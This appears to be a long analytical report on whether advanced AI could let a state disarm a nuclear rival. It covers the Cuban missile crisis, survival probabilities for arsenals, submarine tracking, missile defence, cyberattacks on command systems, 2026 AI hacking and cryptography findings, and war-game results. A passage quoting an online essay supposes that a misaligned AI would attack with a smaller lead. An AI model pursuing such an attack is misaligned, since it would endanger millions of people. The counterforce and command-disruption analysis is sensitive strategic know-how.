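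All these options concerned Cuba. A disarming strike on the Soviet Union would have had to destroy far more targets. If it had destroyed 90 per cent of the 42 Soviet intercontinental missiles, about four would have remained, enough to destroy several cities. It would also have had to destroy more than 500 shorter-range missiles, many probably aimed at Western Europe. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, handed Kennedy the plan for an air strike on Cuba on 20 October, but wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder.

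*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of Kennedy's advisers through the crisis and finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American policy choices. The advisers weighed that risk differently, and Taylor said he did not share McNamara's fear that using nuclear weapons in Cuba would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. The prospect of a small surviving Soviet force deterred Kennedy, but it might not have deterred a president who agreed with Taylor.

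### How close the crisis came to war

Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war had seemed "somewhere between one out of three and even". Sorensen reported this as a remark, apparently not based on a calculation. In Powell's formula for resolve, if prevailing is a gain of 50 and backing down is a loss of 50, a one-in-three risk of disaster is worth running only if the disaster would be a loss of no more than 250, or five times the value of prevailing. Few people would put the harm of a nuclear war that low. Kennedy may have meant any kind of war, or he may have thought that backing down was also seriously dangerous.

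He made his estimate without knowing some of the main dangers. American officials were unsure whether any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, suggested that a blockade might leave the missiles without any. A Soviet ship had already delivered 90 warheads on 4 October, and another arrived with 68 more on 23 October, hours before the quarantine began. Of the 158, 98 were for short-range missiles, cruise missiles and light bombers that could have attacked an invading army. McNamara spoke of 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 42,000.

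The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* judges that an invasion would most likely have triggered the use of the short-range weapons. Norris is more cautious, because historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander ever had authority to fire them. Moscow told him not to fire them without permission, but the weapons seem to have had no locks to stop him. American analysts had refugee reports of short-range missiles early in the crisis and first identified some on 25 October, but they learned about the warheads only decades later.

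Norris finds no evidence that Khrushchev sent these weapons as a deterrent, and they could not deter Kennedy from invading, because he did not know about them. An attacker who underestimates what the victim has left may therefore strike and then suffer retaliation.

Leaders also lacked full control of their own forces. The National Security Archive reports that on 23 October Kennedy, worried about Soviet submarines, telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks, but after speaking to McNamara he allowed charges meant only to make noise. Four days later American ships used small charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, helped calm him. Other Soviet officers have disputed how close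 the captain came to firing.

On the same day, an American U-2 flying to the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles. Kennedy learned of the flight only after the plane had gone off course. Khrushchev pointed out in a letter the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

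### Whether superiority decided the outcome

Khrushchev withdrew his missiles while facing a much larger nuclear force, but scholars still dispute whether the size of that force made him do so. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), concluded that the strategic balance mattered. He saw little sign that superiority made the Americans bolder, but more that inferiority made the Soviets cautious. He also warned that this finding revealed little about basic policy questions. Richard Betts, in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), argued that superiority may have given American presidents some added confidence when making threats but never made them feel safe from retaliation.

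In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) made a stronger claim, using brinkmanship theory to argue that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one and so should win more crises. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he found that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. The data cover 52 pairings of states in crises, but each confrontation is counted once from each side, so there are only about 26 separate confrontations. Many of them involve the same two superpowers.

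By Powell's formula, a lead like the American one might have only a modest effect. If it reduced the loss from a nuclear disaster from 1,000 to 800, while the gain from prevailing and the loss from backing down both stayed at 50, the largest risk the state would accept would rise from 9.5 to 11.8 per cent. That increase might decide the contest only if it was already close.

By contrast, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 meant to force another state to act. Nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a coercive threat works when a state can use the weapon to seize what is in dispute, or to punish the opponent with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons allow neither. They accept that nuclear weapons may deter attacks.

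These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig compares two nuclear states with each other, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with all others, and many of the threats they count were against countries without nuclear weapons. Superiority could help in a contest between nuclear powers even if nuclear threats usually fail. Cuba is also hard to classify. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, Kyle Beardsley used the crisis to show that results may depend on which state is labeled the challenger. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but the Soviet Union had started the dispute by sending them.

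Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject this kind of counting. They argue that crises depend on particular leaders, misjudgements and accidents, and that the leaders responsible found superiority irrelevant at best. They also point out that supposedly superior states have made concessions. Kennedy's secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey fits badly with the claim that superiority let him dictate terms. But he gave up little, since the missiles were obsolete and exposed, and he had already looked into removing them.

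The outcome had other possible causes. The United States had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean and arguably cared more about what happened there. *Threading the Needle* (2025) treats the quarantine and the threat of an air strike and invasion as conventional coercion. In a second paper, which Kitchen forwarded to the Pentagon on 27 October, Garthoff thought Khrushchev now recognised that his position was weak, but it was weak both locally and in nuclear forces. Because the United States had all these advantages at once, the Cuban case alone cannot separate their effects. Berlin is a partial check, because there the United States was superior in nuclear weapons but weaker on the ground. It did not try to stop Khrushchev from backing the construction of the Berlin Wall in 1961.

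Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), suggest that scholars disagree partly because they treat all nuclear crises as alike. They sort crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. A disarming technology would make the incentives to strike first much stronger than they were in 1962, so even if scholars agreed about Cuba, their conclusions might not apply to a crisis involving such a technology.

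### How a disarming technology would differ

| | Cuba in 1962 | A disarming technology |
|---|---|---|
| What each side can see | Launch sites, but not all missiles or warheads | Perhaps factories or data centres, but not what they can do |
| Time to decide | Six days in secret, thirteen in all | Possibly hours |
| Cost of waiting | A stronger rival, with retaliation still possible | Possibly defeat with no means of retaliation |
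| What a surviving remnant can do | Destroy several cities | The same, unless the attack is nearly complete |
| Whether backing down is reversible | Mostly, since both kept their main forces | Perhaps not, if the rival continues |
| Whether the weapon may fail catastrophically for its user | Accidents and unauthorised use | Also loss of control over the technology itself |

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the crisis as a precedent. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme, because the programme would look harmless, might survive an attack, and might seem like science fiction to policymakers. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in 1962, to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially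 if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The Cuban missiles were far from decisive, since the United States would have kept hundreds of weapons even after a surprise attack. If a president would run a serious risk of war over those missiles, a larger shift in power should justify a larger risk. However, Kennedy took that risk to avoid attacking. The crisis is good evidence that nuclear states will confront each other over a coming shift in power, but weaker evidence that they will start a preventive war.

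It also depended on a threat that people could photograph. Kennedy told his advisers that he only now had evidence that would persuade allies of the need to act. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of such ambiguity would be more dangerous than the arrival of artificial general intelligence itself. The Cuban crisis partly supports her argument, because an invasion looked safer to the Americans than it was. But better information can also start a crisis, as clear photographs did in this case.

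The quarantine worked partly because the Soviet build-up needed ships. Sorensen disagreed with Taylor's claim about a last chance because the build-up would stop if Soviet ships did not force their way through. The blockade turned a growing threat into a roughly fixed one and left time to bargain, but, as Kennedy pointed out, it could not stop work on the missiles already in Cuba. A state trying to halt an AI project might cut off the supply of advanced chips, but it would face the same difficulty with chips already installed, and a blockade could not stop improvements in software.

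Time may have mattered most. On 16 October Kennedy expected to order an air strike on the missiles, but four days later he was ready to begin with a blockade. If he had needed to decide on the first day, he would quite possibly have attacked an island with 90 nuclear warheads on it. Norris adds that the forces of 1962 were still immature and that neither side's alerts automatically set off the other's, which probably helped to keep the peace. A technology that could disarm a country in an hour would remove much of that slack, and a rival afraid of it might keep its own weapons ready to launch at shorter notice.

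Backing down was easier in 1962 as well. Khrushchev gave up a quick way to strengthen his position but kept his arsenal at home, and the Soviet Union built many more intercontinental missiles over the next decade. Kennedy removed the Jupiters from Turkey, and in April 1963 a submarine with sixteen Polaris missiles visited the port of Izmir to show that Turkey was still protected. Both sides could still retaliate after making these concessions. A state that stopped work on a decisive technology while its rival secretly continued might never be able to catch up. Verification would be harder too, because inspectors can count missiles going onto a ship but cannot easily prove that nobody has kept a copy of a program.

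In 1962, each country's nuclear weapons posed a limited danger to the country that owned them. During the alert, American bombers made 2,511 flights carrying nuclear weapons without an accident. B-52s carrying nuclear weapons later crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The worst outcomes in Cuba required someone to fire a weapon and someone else to fire back, so each leader could reduce the danger by restraining his own forces. Kennedy suggested telling Turkey and Italy not to fire their Jupiter missiles even if the Soviet Union attacked them.

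Superintelligence could be catastrophic without any fighting. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might gain a decisive lead over its rivals and then lose control of the system that provided it. Restraint would also protect each side less than it did during the missile crisis. Kennedy could expect that if he did not start a nuclear war, Khrushchev probably would not either. But a government that holds back a dangerous system may expect its rival to deploy one anyway, as in Tan's model.

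## Engineering estimates of whether a nuclear power could be disarmed

Kennedy's advisers could not promise to destroy even thirty missiles whose locations they knew. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of weapons, many of them hidden.

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one before anyone can launch it. On average, ten survive. If each weapon's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a chance of about 99.95 per cent against each.

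| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

Larger arsenals raise the standard further. According to Pimpale, the Pentagon's figure for China in 2025 was 600 weapons. Against an arsenal of that size, the standard would be 99.98 per cent.

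An attacker willing to absorb some retaliation does not need to destroy every weapon. If each weapon has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that no more than two survive is 68 per cent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the dispute over such outcomes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Most academic strategists think that if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the United States would be devastated, so destroying the other nine-tenths would achieve little. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the comments under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, its author writes that a misaligned AI, or a government that cared little about its citizens,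 would need a smaller lead before it risked an attack.

### When weapons share a fate

The figures in the table assume independence, which is seldom realistic. Imagine that all 200 weapons are on one submarine, which the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking. The average number of survivors is still ten, but now the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of complete success and a 5 per cent chance of facing all 200. (The example is less far-fetched than it sounds, since Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.)

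Weapons also share a command system. Suppose a cyberattack has a 90 per cent chance of blocking every launch order until the attacker has found and destroyed the weapons that survived the first wave, and otherwise has no effect. The attacker then has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, even if the first wave has only a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon.

A single failure that affects many strikes at once can also ruin an attack. Suppose planners correctly calculate a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon if their targeting software works, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the software has a hidden flaw, which would cut the figure to 50 per cent. The chance of destroying every weapon falls from 90 to 81 per cent, and if the flaw exists, about 100 weapons survive. Complete success is still likely, even though the average chance of destroying any given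 weapon is 95 per cent, the same as in the first example, where complete success was almost impossible. A leader therefore learns very little from an average success rate without also knowing what could make many weapons survive together.

A nuclear force is harder to disarm if its weapons do not all share one weakness. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers, so an attacker would need a different method for each. An attacker facing four independent tasks, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each, would complete all four only 66 per cent of the time.

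### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and other noise drowns out. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An attacker would have to locate every submarine at sea at the same moment and track each one until a weapon reached it.

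However, the number of submarines at sea may be small, since most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol in peacetime, as pimpale points out. An attacker with a 98 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of five submarines would have about a 90 per cent chance of sinking all five. Concentrating many warheads on a few submarines protects the warheads only as long as the submarines stay hidden.

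AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many instruments. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a shorter version of his newsletter analysis, imagines a system in which satellites search for traces of submarines and underwater drones follow the submarines. Pimpale acknowledges that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily and that today's drones cannot operate well enough on their own. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028.

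The defender can jam sensors, broadcast recorded submarine noise, or keep its submarines in protected home waters. James Fearon, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, repeats a suggestion that countries could station submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites a forecast by the analyst Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

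But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Even so, Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. Lalwani describes a contest between hiders and finders, in which the trucks move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Finding them in huge numbers of satellite images is the kind of task AI does well. In most published models, the attacker covers the remaining search area with nuclear warheads, so AI would not have to find a truck's exact position. Narrowing the search area would reduce the number of warheads needed.

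Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, dig tunnels, or drive the launchers faster. Nine convincing decoys for every launcher would give the attacker ten times as many targets. But all this assumes that the launchers are on the move. In peacetime both countries keep them in garrisons at known locations, so pimpale considers a peacetime surprise attack the most feasible kind. As with Kaysen's plan, a crisis that put forces on alert would make success less likely.

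### Striking silos before they can fire

Silos are easy to find. Their missiles survive an attack either because the silos are hard to destroy or because the missiles are launched after sensors detect the attack but before it lands, a policy called launch on warning. An attacker therefore needs very accurate weapons that arrive quickly.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that a nuclear power could be disarmed. In a 2006 article that pimpale summarises, they counted 799 aiming points for an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces and estimated that hitting them would take 2,890 warheads. They expected Russian leaders to need at least fifteen minutes to understand the warning and respond, by which time most of their weapons would be gone. The scenario assumed that Russia was on low alert, and its forces had not yet recovered from the Soviet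 collapse. Russia has since improved its air defences and warning systems. Pimpale thinks this would rule out bombers in the first wave but otherwise change little, because leaders would still have too little time to decide.

Lieber and Press returned to the subject in 2017 and drew attention to accuracy. A weapon that lands within a few metres of a silo can be much smaller and still destroy it. Pimpale estimates that a strike with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, far fewer than even Kaysen's limited plan of 1961 would have killed. Greater accuracy would thus weaken the moral restraint on an attack as well as the protection silos offer.

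A threatened state can respond by building more silos. Lieber and Press's plan uses about 3.6 warheads per aiming point, so an attacker would need about 360 extra warheads to target a hundred new silos, and probably more because silos are unusually hard targets. China's arsenal has grown from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon forecasts 1,000 by 2030. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a wider move away from arms control. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. France announced a larger arsenal the following month. These build-ups have several causes, but they make every country involved harder to disarm.

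Launch on warning is quicker to adopt. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows for it, and so does a Chinese military document that Pimpale quotes. However, launch on warning is vulnerable to false alarms. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake.

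### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence makes an imperfect first strike more useful. If a strike destroys 95 per cent of 200 weapons and the victim launches the remaining ten, the defence needs about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the strike destroys 99 per cent, only two remain, and the defence needs about a 95 per cent chance of stopping each.

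The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale. If misses were independent, the interceptors would have a 72 per cent chance of stopping ten single warheads. If two convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, the defence would have to spread its interceptors over thirty objects, and the chance of stopping all ten warheads would fall to about 2 per cent.

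In January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome. Winter-Levy mentions a cost of around $3.5 trillion over twenty years for a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys. But because they circle the Earth, most are too far away to reach it at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number of interceptors needed to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile at more than 1,600.

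Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, they could stop roughly sixty missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. That might be enough to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which is his intended use. It would fall far short against an intact Russian force, so the shield's usefulness depends on how much of that force the first strike destroys.

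A rival can also deliver nuclear weapons in ways that a missile defence would not stop. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory in advance.

### Silencing the command system

If orders cannot reach the weapons, an attacker may not need to destroy them all at once. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communication links. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker here, and the hardest to assess from outside.

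An attacker would have to break into the command system beforehand and stay hidden. A defender that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. States can isolate critical computers from outside networks (air-gapping) and use several systems that run on different software. Fearon also suggests protecting orders with random codes printed on paper and held by both sender and receiver. He stresses that disabling a command system is only temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

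Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. In pimpale's account, it passed authority to officers in a bunker, and a retired Soviet general said that planners had rejected full automation as too dangerous, though people often describe the system as fully automatic. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. An attacker would face the same uncertainty, and could not assume that killing a president or cutting his communications would prevent retaliation.

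### Could cheap research tip the balance?

Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has so far been impossible because of expense rather than physical limits. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the side building interceptors.

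His example requires the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold. The article forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make an interceptor as expensive as the missile. (The longer analysis gives the fall as "orders of magnitude".) The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. A defense in orbit would need 1,600 per missile, so at $100,000 per interceptor, the defender would spend $160 million for every $1 million missile that a rival added at the same launch area. Interceptors on the ground avoid that problem, but decoys make interception harder.

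Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing and delivering their products. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production and delivery costs would also have to drop to between a fifth and a third of their present level.

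Pimpale answers that production also involves much engineering and paperwork, and that the price of components includes other firms' research. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Documentation and security clearances add further costs to military products. Large savings therefore seem possible, but the forecast depends on factories and suppliers as much as on clever designs.

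The argument rests on speed as well as cost. A state with better automated research might build a sensor, see how its rival hides from it, and have an improved version ready before the rival has finished hiding. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. He expects AI to complete multi-day software tasks by the early 2030s. The best models of late 2026 already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI may be ready sooner than he expects. But he also expects physical experiments to become the bottleneck, and faster software development would reach that bottleneck sooner without removing it.

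### What an attacker could not know in advance

Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that even superintelligence could not make a disarming strike work. According to Fearon, Geist's argument is about sensor fusion, which means combining incomplete and conflicting readings into one picture of where everything is. The number of possible explanations of the readings grows so quickly with the number of objects and sensors that no computer, not even a quantum one, could work through them. The defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by using decoys.

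The usual objection to such proofs is that computers often find good answers to problems they cannot solve perfectly, and an attacker needs only the right explanation, not every possible one. This objection is weaker here than in most fields because the opponent deliberately creates hard cases, and the attacker could lose several cities after a few wrong answers. Still, Geist's conclusion is probably too strong. Winter-Levy agrees with him that the problem is extremely hard but is not sure that it is impossible.

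Missing information limits an attacker more firmly than computing power does. If a submarine commander chooses a route by rolling dice in private, no amount of reasoning can predict it. The attacker has to observe the submarine, and better analysis will not help where the attacker's sensors pick up nothing.

Fearon's main point is that nobody can rehearse the attack. It would have thousands of steps, involving sensors, missiles, software and people. If 1,000 of them were essential and each worked 99.99 per cent of the time, the whole plan would have a 90 per cent chance of working. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance would be only 37 per cent. Planners can include spares so that fewer steps are essential, but they would still have to know how reliable each part was. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon's chance of escaping was below 0.05 per cent, they would need about 6,000 realistic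 trials without an escape.

An attacker could test parts of a disarming strike by firing missiles on ranges and practising following its own submarines, and it could simulate the rest. Such tests would reveal ordinary faults but would be much worse at revealing a problem that makes many weapons fail together, such as a type of decoy the attacker has never seen. A simulation contains only the countermeasures its designers thought of. Better AI might identify more, though Fearon points out that planners would have trouble telling whether its forecasts were any better.

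Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with a stated certainty of 100 percent. To act on this, the president would have to order a nuclear attack based on a capability that no one had ever used. Doubts about the capability might restrain a leader even if the locations were correct. Horowitz warns of the opposite error. People often overestimate new military technologies at first and later trust them too little. A leader who overestimated the system might accept the locations when they were wrong.

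Fearon admits that some imaginable abilities would defeat every countermeasure. If AI could control the minds of a country's leaders or its missile crews, air-gapped computers and hidden submarines would not protect it. He considers this fanciful. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a state might use AI to try to persuade its rival's leaders not to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that this would work well against leaders who have no AI advice of their own, and less well against those who do.

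### Which side would adapt faster

The two sides of this debate disagree about whether a threatened state could restore its protection before its rival was ready to attack. An attack becomes possible if the attacker can build what it needs in less time than the defender takes to notice and then respond.

The defender seems to have enough time to respond to the hardware Pimpale describes. Rivals would see tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit. The Trump administration estimates that building the Golden Dome will take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. If a rival took a year to recognise the danger and another to build decoys and spread out its launchers, it would finish a year before the system was complete. It would not need equally good AI, because netting and decoy trucks are old technology.

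Pimpale replies that the contest would continue. A leading state would expect the decoys and already be working on ways to recognise them. Each further round would cost the lagging state more than the leader, until it could no longer keep up. This argument is reasonable for a long contest fought with similar kinds of equipment, but less convincing where a cheap change, such as a new hiding place, forces the attacker to replace a fleet of satellites, even if AI designs the new ones quickly.

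A breakthrough in software could be much harder to notice, as Winter-Levy himself points out. The United States might suddenly become far better at interpreting the images and signals it already collects, and nothing visible would change, so the defender would have no reason to respond. Such a breakthrough could reveal mobile launchers, and perhaps some submarines, but it could not put interceptors into orbit. It would therefore be most dangerous to a country with few weapons, few submarines at sea and no habit of launching on warning.

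Slow institutions delay both attackers and defenders. Perry World House expects military organisations to absorb AI over years, not months, however fast the models improve. Winter-Levy expects testing, training and political approval to delay an attacker. A defender also has to recognise the threat, find the money and retrain its crews, and even a superpower can be slow to do this, as the Soviet navy was in responding to American tracking.

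*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that a nuclear arsenal gives a state more time, but that this helps only if the state can use the time to develop its own AI. On this view, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has a strong AI industry. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might hold out for years and then fall too far behind to recover. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or pressure. Assessing countries separately seems more useful than giving a single verdict on whether AI will end deterrence, though the paper probably underestimates how long simple countermeasures could keep a large and varied arsenal dangerous.

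Those countermeasures still carry the risk of accidental war that Wohlstetter warned about. Horowitz adds a newer danger, which is that states are more likely to use AI in risky ways in their nuclear forces if they lose confidence in their ability to retaliate.

### What the cyber and cryptography findings of 2026 show

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range three to thirteen months).

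The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But organisations were also spending much more on the search, with up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic alone, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that experts and other AI tools had already examined closely.

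The curl result is probably the more relevant one for nuclear command systems, because states have strong reasons to inspect them. Command systems may be harder to attack than curl, since anyone can read curl's code but an attacker may never see a command system's. However, fewer outsiders have examined secret military software, and it may contain old mistakes that nobody has looked for.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it. With a 30 per cent chance per attempt, a hacker has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a state trying to silence a nuclear command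 system at the start of a war would have only one attempt.

None of these tests involved a nuclear command system. They do show that a new model can quickly exceed the previous trend in a skill that matters for disarmament, so a defence that was adequate when last inspected may not stay adequate. The same skill can help defenders find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them.

The cryptography findings are relevant to how states protect and authenticate messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use.

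More serious findings followed. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting American government secrets, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Three days after the NSA's call, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards or pose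 an immediate threat to the public.

The reports were easy to confuse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) explains that Anthropic had announced a different result earlier that week, a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, and that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Government agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which military systems, if any, are exposed.

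These discoveries are strong evidence that AI can find weaknesses that specialists have missed for years. They also qualify Fearon's point about testing. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. (The AES result is much harder to check.) A state that broke a rival's cipher could therefore confirm its success on messages it had already intercepted, without alerting anyone, but it could not test the rest of a disarming strike this way.

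Reading an enemy's messages would also not by itself prevent a launch. It might reveal where forces are or help an attacker forge an order, but a submarine crew with instructions for what to do if it loses contact could still fire. Some codes also do not depend on difficult mathematics. No computer can recover a message if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. The printed codes that Fearon suggests could work this way.

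The episode also provides a rare measurement of how fast a countermeasure can follow a discovery. The replacement standards already existed, and both companies had planned to adopt them over several years. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their most critical systems. So even two of the most capable technology companies, with a solution ready, will have spent months with known weaknesses they had not fully removed. A state that found such a weakness and kept quiet could exploit its rivals for longer, but it could not count on being the only one to know, since two companies made discoveries of this kind separately.

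## War games, experiments and simulated crises

No country has had a technology that could disarm a nuclear rival, so there is no record of how leaders would use one. War games are a partial substitute. Researchers put people, or more recently language models, in charge of an imaginary state and record what they decide in a crisis. They can estimate how much one feature of the crisis matters by varying it at random.

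### An attack on the rival's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to simulating a disarming technology. It had 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. Of the players, 71 per cent were American and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent identified themselves as nuclear experts.

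In the first scenario, an equally strong rival stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, the rival invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using them first.

The researchers randomly varied what each team knew about cyberattacks. Some teams had an "exploit", a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system. They learned from their briefing that it had a high probability of success and would stop the rival from launching for an unknown length of time. Other teams learned that the rival had such an exploit against them. The remaining teams received either both pieces of information or neither.

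| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none to use | none to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none to use | none to use | 0% |

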